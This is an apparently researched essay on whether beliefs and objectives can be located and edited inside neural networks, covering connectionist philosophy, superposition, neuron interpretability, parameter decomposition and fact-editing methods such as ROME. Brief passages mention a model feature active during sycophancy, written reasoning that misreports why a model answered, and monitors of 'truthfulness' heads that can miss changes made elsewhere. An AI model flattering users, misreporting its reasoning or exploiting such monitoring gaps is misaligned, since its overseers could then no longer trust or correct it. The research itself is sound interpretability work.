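| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
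| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

Network A also generalised. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it had seen neither in training.

The two networks' weights differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match the differences to the added sentence. But in the older "semantic network" models of memory, each proposition has its own node and links, so a researcher can delete one proposition without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues add that countless different networks could store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature that a theory of networks could describe. In folk psychology, though, everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a respect that explains what they do.

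Comparing the weights gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Two networks trained on identical lists from different random starting weights would also have different weights throughout. In the Hopfield network, storing a pattern changed every weight, yet subtraction removed that pattern exactly.

The sentences may not be separate items either. Every property of dogs and cats has a code with at least four 1s, and every property of fish in the first sixteen sentences has a code with exactly two 1s. A network could answer all sixteen by learning that one regularity, and the same rule gives the right answers for cats' legs and cats' scales. If Network A learned something like this rule, we shouldn't expect it to have sixteen separate parts.

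### Deleting "Fish have eggs"

The table also lets us work out whether one sentence in Network B could be edited. In the training set, only eggs activate the ninth and tenth input units, which carry the first two digits of the property code. The weights leaving those units therefore have no effect on the other sixteen answers.

Changing four of these weights is enough to delete the belief. Each change adjusts the weight from the ninth input to one hidden unit, so that the unit's total for "Fish have eggs" equals its total for "Fish have fleas". The hidden units then respond identically to both sentences, so the network classifies both as false. Its other sixteen answers don't change.

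This edit passes the tests of efficacy and specificity on the training list, but only because of how the codes happen to be written. It would disturb the network's response to any other animal with eggs. The four weights also don't contain the belief, because the original answer depended on the rest of the network too.

The same method fails for "Dogs have fur". Adding the input codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" gives the same list of numbers as adding those for "Cats have fur" and "Dogs have paws". So if a change to the weights entering a hidden unit leaves the unit's totals for three of these sentences the same, it leaves the fourth the same too. Retraining might still make the network deny that dogs have fur without reversing its other answers, but not by changing the first layer's response to that sentence alone.

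So Ramsey and colleagues are right about some of the propositions their network stores and wrong about at least one. Whether a proposition can be removed by itself depends on the proposition and on how the inputs represent it. Comparing how widely the weights differ would not show whether it can be.

### Looking for beliefs in activations and dispositions

Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested looking at activations instead. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages). Each sentence produces its own pattern, so each pattern could be a belief.

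Ramsey and colleagues reply that activations don't last the way beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without thinking about it until now. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, so its activation patterns cannot be the many beliefs it continues to hold while it processes something else.

As a repair, Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed identifying a lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when given the sentence. The network has this disposition even when it isn't processing the sentence, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately. Because the same weights underlie all the dispositions, Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to play a part in an inference while another does not.

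Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this demands too much. The older models don't store every lasting belief as a separate item either, because a person has too many. Their defenders treat most of them as dispositions, but have not explained how such a belief comes to take part in a thought.

Her main objection is to the third premise. A representation spread over many units can still have effects, even if no separate part of the network holds it. In her view, folk psychology requires only that beliefs and desires be inner states with meanings and effects. Six-year-olds can competently explain people's actions by their beliefs, and there is no evidence that they have any view about how brains realise those beliefs.

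Egan supports this with an analogy to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says has a distinct role in heredity but probably no distinct chemical description. This is a poor example, because by the late 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid. Her general point doesn't depend on the example, but it does more to justify using the word "belief" than to help someone edit a network, who needs to know which weights to change.

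### Can two desires act separately through the same units?

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a network as a counterexample to the claim that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which someone can add or delete a single representation.

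A made-up version of Alice shows how this could work for desires. Let e be how active her desire to send e-mail is, and a how active her desire to see her assistant is. Two units in the middle of the network have the values e + a and e − a, so each carries both desires. The output, her tendency to go to the office, is 1.5 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second, which equals 2e + a. She goes if the output reaches 1.

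If only the e-mail desire is active (e = 1, a = 0), the units have values 1 and 1, and she goes. If only the other desire is active, they have values 1 and −1, and she also goes. Both units and both outgoing weights are in use each time, yet it is clear which desire moved her. The e-mail desire can also be removed on its own. Subtracting the average of the two units from each of them removes e and leaves a unchanged, whereas switching off either unit damages both desires.

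A defender of the 1990 argument can object that the storage here is not truly distributed, because each desire has its own direction in activation space. That seems fair, but a separate direction for each desire is most of what someone editing the network would want. Ramsey and colleagues had already admitted that they could not rule out a hidden discrete code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. Methods that split trained weights into separate parts are attempts to find such a code.

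Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that people often have a second reason that would have led to the same action. Suppose Alice went because of her e-mail desire, but her other desire would have made her go if she had had no e-mail to send. Clark's test then wrongly rules out the e-mail desire as the cause. In the toy network, reading the two units as well as asking what would have happened solves the problem, because the units show that a was 0. In a real network, someone first has to find the combination of units that measures a.

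Daniel Dennett rejects the second premise, which makes the search unnecessary. On a common reading of him, someone has a belief or desire if attributing it to them makes their behavior predictable. Stich notes that, on this view, no discovery about an organism's internal machinery could show that it lacks beliefs if it behaves in the right ways. Egan objects that when we say someone quit smoking because she thought it was harming her, we mean that her belief was a cause of her quitting.

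### From beliefs to desires

Ramsey and colleagues say that their argument extends straightforwardly to desires, but their demonstration does not, because Networks A and B only classify sentences and have no goals. The replies to their argument also vary in how well they apply to desires.

Dennett's defence carries over best to goals. It treats a goal as something close to what the first section called a behavioural objective, so the CoinRun agent has a goal if attributing one to it predicts where it runs. But the goal could then be real even if there were no part of the network to edit. Egan's defence also covers both beliefs and desires, since she discusses them together throughout.

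It is also natural to treat desires as dispositions, perhaps more so than beliefs, because wanting something is largely a readiness to act. Identifying a desire with an activation pattern is harder. A researcher can present "Dogs have fur" and record the response, but showing an agent a coin produces a pattern that might reflect only recognition of the coin. To count as a desire, the pattern would have to track what the agent chooses across many situations, including those where it sees a coin but wants something else.

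The reply from intervention should work for desires if their contributions can be separated, as they can in the toy version of Alice. But that example assumes the separation, and Forster and Saidel's counterexample concerns representations in general, so neither is evidence that objectives are separable in trained networks.

### Chalmers on reading a system's goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) turned the question into a research programme. He asks for methods for working out an AI system's propositional attitudes from its weights, activations, history and surroundings. Like Block and Jackson, he separates lasting attitudes, which he places in the weights, from active ones, which he places in the activations. He avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by using a notion of a goal broad enough that even a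 thermostat has one.

Finding the concepts a system is using would not be enough to identify its objectives. If *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition would not reveal the system's attitude towards it, since a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one.

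Chalmers aims for a "thought logger" that would keep a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and the goal of making that move. A complete list could be infinite, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One of his solutions is to record only active attitudes, but that would leave out a goal that is stored in the weights and has not yet been triggered.

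He found no broad and reliable method for this as of January 2025, and goals were a weak point of all four approaches that he reviewed:

- Causal tracing, which finds the activations that matter most for recalling a fact, tests one prespecified fact at a time and had been used only for belief or knowledge.
- Probes can recover the state of a game board, but training one requires examples with known answers. For goals, someone would already need independent information about what the system wants.
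- Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as a few active features out of millions, are better at finding concepts than propositions. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that this could be a trait and need not be an explicit goal of flattering people.
- The written reasoning of a language model comes in sentences and sometimes mentions goals. It can also misreport why the model gave an answer, and leave out attitudes that mattered.

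Chalmers endorses the principle that a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This raises a further difficulty, because the same action fits many pairs of belief and desire. An agent that runs to the right-hand wall may want to reach the wall, or it may want a coin and believe the coin is there. An edit that sends the agent elsewhere could have changed either the desire or the belief, and only a change in the desire would be a change of objective.

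## Splitting trained weights into separate parts

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that shared weights might still hide a discrete code. One obstacle to finding it is that units are often polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If most units are like this, overwriting one to change one behaviour would disturb others.

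### More features than units

The usual explanation has been superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wall. A layer of 100 units has room for 100 directions at right angles to each other, so it can store 100 features without interference. Superposition means storing more than 100 features by letting their directions overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed how this can arise. Its network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature's direction is its column of weights in W. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the same weights store a feature and read it back. When features were often present together, training gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the rest. When features were sparse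 (each usually absent), the network stored more of them than it had units.

Suppose there are three features (a coin, a wall and a gap) but only two hidden units. The features' weights point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the coin, (−0.5, 0.87) for the wall and (−0.5, −0.87) for the gap. Let b be zero. If only the coin is present, h is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the output matches the input. If the coin and the wall are both present, they interfere with each other, and the output for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every output is zero.

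This arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. Interference is also weaker in bigger networks. Two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, typically have a dot product of about 0.01, compared with −0.5 here.

The table gives the network's output for the coin, wall and gap, in that order, after three attempts to edit it.

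| Edit | Coin only | Wall only | Gap only | Coin and wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Switch off unit 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Switch off unit 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Set both of the wall's weights to zero | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Switching off unit 1 removes the coin but weakens the wall and the gap. Switching off unit 2 leaves the network unable to tell a wall from a gap. Setting only the wall's first weight to zero isn't enough, because it leaves the wall at 0.75. Deleting the wall's whole column removes the wall and improves the response to the coin when a wall is present. As in the Hopfield network, an editor who knows the right combination of weights can remove one item from shared storage.

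The right combination is obvious here only because each input is already labelled with a feature. Inside a large network, nobody supplies the labels.

Units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In the toy version of Alice, both units carried both desires, even though the desires' directions were at right angles.

### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already separate

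In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car unit famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks this neuron (the field's word for a hidden unit) responds to a V-shaped contour. It also fires for V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

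Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

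His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns as it learns. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last patterns might think the neuron had two unrelated purposes.

Cammarata's main evidence for modern language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The model's neurons can have strong positive or negative activations, and he judges each sign, which he calls a "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how much importance he gives weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

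A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to that model with newer tools and judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. Using the same model makes the comparison better, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable may still have changed along with the tools.

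Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection among others. IBTimes UK reported that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Almost any set of inputs has something in common if the description is vague enough. Reinterpreting a neuron as a V-shape neuron is stronger than just naming what the known examples share, because it can be tested by checking which other objects activate the neuron.

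Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions in this way. Given written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the one in Cammarata's title.

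They also found that most neurons hardly matter for any one word-piece. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only some blocks of neurons at a time, and silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of those neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand even if their individual neurons are more selective, because each prediction depends on more neurons.

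Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's processing can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. This weakens one reason for training a second network to interpret the first.

### Why a readable neuron may still be a poor place to edit

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found evidence that neurons have one job each and that one job can depend on many neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on two unrelated topics but helps produce the word "John" for both: a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Neurons added two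 unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was readable even though it was not stored in one place. Editing only the clearest neuron would probably fail the efficacy test, while editing the whole group might fail the specificity test, because neurons such as the "John" one are also used for other facts.

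Neurons are more useful for steering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with the fixed output directions of individual neurons as with trained methods. But steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model's own tendency came from that direction.

Hindustan Times reported that Nanda raised a related worry about completeness. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could, in combination with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that understanding neurons one by one is not the same as knowing what the network pursues. Cammarata seems to accept some of this. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will have to look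 for. He thinks mapping the whole network first may be easier than searching for "deception" directly.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activations, but they don't show which weights to edit. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

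1. **Write the weights as a sum.** Each weight matrix becomes W = Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ. Every term in the sum is a rank-one matrix with input direction v_c and output direction u_c. There can be more of these components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever they leave out, so the total always equals the original weights, and training keeps Δ small.
2. **Estimate which components each input needs.** A separate network gives every component a causal importance g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential), for each word-piece.
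3. **Remove the rest and compare the output.** The procedure multiplies each component by a number m between g and 1 and runs the network with the resulting weights. An essential component stays whole, while an unimportant one can shrink by any amount. The output should hardly change.
4. **Penalise complexity.** The training loss rises with the total importance, so that each input uses few components. It rises further for components that many inputs use, which discourages unrelated computations from sharing one component.

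In the three-feature network, the correct split has one component for each column of W. When only the coin is present, the wall and gap components can shrink or disappear without changing the output.

The third step is the most demanding, because the output must stay roughly the same under any combination of removals. Without this requirement, a decomposition could include an arbitrary matrix A and its negative, −A, even though neither is a real part of the network. They sum to zero, so removing both would be harmless and both would look unimportant, even though removing only one could change the output drastically.

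### From toy networks to a small language model

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, and it recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition. But each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the memory of the original network.

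*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs by using rank-one components, and tested them by removing them at random. One of its test cases was Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where the correct components are the columns of W. Later work applied the method to one layer of GPT2-small and to a toy transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In the toy transformer it found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word-piece and copy what came next. These tests are convincing because researchers already knew the right answer, but the mechanisms found were computations, not objectives.

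Testing random removals can miss serious errors. Suppose that half of 100 supposedly unimportant components each raise an output by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1. Shrinking them all by random amounts typically changes the output by only about 0.3, because the effects largely cancel. Removing only the 50 that raise it changes it by 5. VPD therefore also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains the components so that even this combination has little effect.

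Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 2,600 times fewer than GPT-3. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were used. Processing each word-piece required 205 of them on average. Many had recognisable roles. Components in the attention layers often spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would have missed them. One pair of components, for instance, together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

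The split was far from perfect. With every component switched on and Δ removed, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the components of nonzero importance switched on, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some components also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or negative.

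The adversarial test revealed a bigger weakness. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of difference that is zero when they agree, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the result still matters for editing because removing a few combinations of components that appear irrelevant to a behaviour may be disastrous, even if most combinations are safe to remove.

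They also edited the model by hand, using its components to rewrite part of the computation behind its predictions about emotions. They present this as a proof of concept that understanding components can make the effects of an edit predictable. The edit changed how a small model predicts text, so it is evidence about editing a skill rather than an objective.

Whether it would work in a larger model is in dispute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that VPD's components are uninterpretable in larger models and poor for editing. Its authors have reason to favor their own method, but Bushnaq and colleagues' results come only from the small model.

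### No component yet corresponds to an objective

Every neuron and component described here represents a feature or carries out a computation, and none has been shown to be an objective. The neurons closest to motives are probably those Cammarata found for feelings and social cues. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata mentions one that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. A model needs such a neuron to follow a story about a satisfied shopper, whether or not the model itself prefers bargains.

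A component would count as part of an objective only if it affected what a network chooses when its candidate goals conflict, as the coin and the end wall did in CoinRun. Toy networks that rebuild their inputs and a small model that predicts text are poorly suited to testing this, because neither has to choose between goals.

VPD might also handle objectives badly. It assumes that networks use different parts for different inputs, but an agent with a single target might use the part that sets that target at almost every step. The penalty on frequently used components would then favour breaking that part up. If a goal never affects the outputs in the data, all its weights would look unimportant, and nothing in the procedure would gather them into one component. Finding that goal would require data from situations where it changes the network's outputs.

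## Editing facts in GPT models: does knowing the location help?

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" without pursuing an objective, so editing a fact is different from editing an objective. Facts still provide the most thorough test of whether locating something in a network helps with editing it. Researchers can take thousands of facts with known answers, edit each one in many places, and check whether the places that looked most important were the best ones to edit.

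The models in this section are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each word-piece of a text, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads add information from earlier word-pieces. Then a feed-forward block, a small network with two weight matrices, adds its output, working on one word-piece at a time.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

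1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but set the activations at one layer and one word-piece back to their saved values. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much those activations matter.

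Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running total at layer 15 on the subject's last word-piece recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs on that word-piece recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

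Causal tracing restores activations, so it gives only indirect evidence about weights. Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights of a middle block can store a fact by trying to write one into them.

### The ROME edit

Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes the second weight matrix, W, of one feed-forward block. It treats W as a lookup table, with the activations entering W as the key and the output as the value.

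To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first puts short random openings before the subject and averages the activations that enter W at the subject's last word-piece. This average is the key, k\*. ROME then uses gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

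Many changes to W would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. If D is the change, it minimises the sum of ‖Dk‖² over the other keys k, subject to (W + D)k\* = v\*. The solution is

D = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the other keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the edit respond less to directions in which the other keys have large components. The denominator scales the change so that the edited matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*.

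For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix. Suppose the key (1, 0) has occurred four times and (0, 1) once, so C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). We want the new key (1, 1) to give (1, 3.5) instead of (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ is (0, 2.5)/1.25 = (0, 2). The change D has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 2).

| Key | Original output | After the ROME edit | After an edit that ignores C |
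|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (1, 1) | (1, 3.5) | (1, 3.5) |
| (1, 0), used four times | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1.25) |
| (0, 1), used once | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2.25) |

Both edits produce the target output. ROME disturbs the common key less than the other edit does and the rare key more. Its total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.25 + 4 = 5, compared with about 7.8 for the other edit.

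To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model rates the false answer as more likely than the true one. Generalisation is the same percentage for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer stays more likely. These were the results for GPT-2 XL in 2022, with one edit at a time:

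| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. After the Curie edit, the model described him as a physician in several contexts and still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text produced after limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

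Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at every layer and at several word-pieces. The edit worked best at the last word-piece of the subject and generalised best in the middle layers, consistent with the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Where tracing points and where edits succeed

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores each fact, a fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to edit at layer 17 than a fact that traces to layer 3. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on individual facts.

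Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it already completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT usually make their edits. They edited each fact at nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

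The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME left tracing little to explain, because its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two versions of limited fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five adjacent layers. They used these methods and ROME for four further tasks:

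- restoring the answer the model had given under noise
- erasing a fact
- strengthening a fact the model already knew
- making the model give the right answer even when noise hides the subject

The layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more room for tracing to help, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship was in the last task, which is almost the same as causal tracing, and only for the fine-tuning methods. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

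The result held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, rephrased prompts, and another way of locating facts. It may not hold for larger models or for knowledge that doesn't fit into short English sentences. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing altogether, since it helped to show that feed-forward blocks and the last word-piece of the subject are important on average, but it doesn't show where to edit a particular fact.

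### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough addition from one layer can outweigh the additions from several others. If layers 5 to 9 add "Seattle", an edit at layer 12 can add a stronger push towards "Paris", and an edit at an earlier layer might work too. On this account, a successful edit shows that a layer could store a fact, not that it does. The weaker claim is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their explanation. Transformers usually break when someone reorders their layers, so it should matter where information enters.

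Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a more detailed explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Causal tracing is one form of it, and other forms copy only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction.

Their toy network has three hidden units. An input x gives them the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals the input. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is dormant, because it is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

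An experimenter could run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 3. Patching only the first unit or only the second doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction that gives them equal weight changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The experimenter would think that this direction carried the input, when the patch had switched on the second unit because the first unit's value differed between the two runs.

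In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each feed-forward block turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues replaced a block's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction that strongly changed the model's behaviour.

They then showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. In GPT-2 XL, these interventions depended heavily on the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. Without that part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A rank-one edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact, which would explain why ROME succeeds at so many layers.

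This also suggests checking a direction by removing its disconnected part and patching again. In a task where GPT-2 Small had to choose between two names, patching a misleading direction reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part. For a direction in the running total that the model really used, removing that part reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.) Patching can therefore still locate something if researchers test how the patch works as well as whether it changes the output.

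### The best possible edit at random places

An edit may work better at one location than at another because the editing method suits the first location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, removed this problem by searching for the best edit at each location before comparing the locations. Their target was truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a stored fact or a learned objective.

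Wang and Veitch began with an earlier result about Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes had identified the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and shifting those activations in the "true" direction made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this method worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

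Next they trained a rank-one change in each layer to favour truthful answers over false ones, but restricted its effect to the chosen heads. With the 16 probed heads, this worked about as well as training the same kind of change across all the heads. It often worked just as well with sets of 16 random heads, including sets that had seemed useless before.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as the full set, though none of the five had stood out in the probing. Truthfulness can't be located in five separate heads that each seem to be enough, so editing a single head doesn't prove that truthfulness is located there, even when the result is the best anyone could expect.

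Each single-head edit acted through one head, but its strength depended on all 32 heads in the layer, so the information that triggered it could have come from other heads. The original claim is still unsupported, because edits to the 16 probed heads also used information from all 32 and did no better than edits to random heads.

Wang and Veitch found that the probed heads were slightly better for changing the model's scores on fixed multiple-choice answers, so those heads may have some connection with what the model "knows", even if not with what it writes. Someone monitoring only those heads for signs that the model was about to be untruthful could still miss a change made elsewhere.

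### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how researchers have looked for locations. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. Causal tracing ranks parts of a network by their effect on the final answer, whereas Guo and colleagues examined what each part does in producing that answer.

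Earlier work on sports facts had divided recall into two stages. First, some feed-forward blocks use an athlete's name to look up the sport and add it to the running total. Later parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Guo and colleagues suspected that methods that locate facts based on the model's output tend to pick the extraction stage. An edit there would stop the model from giving the old answer in one format, but the old fact would still be available to other parts of the model.

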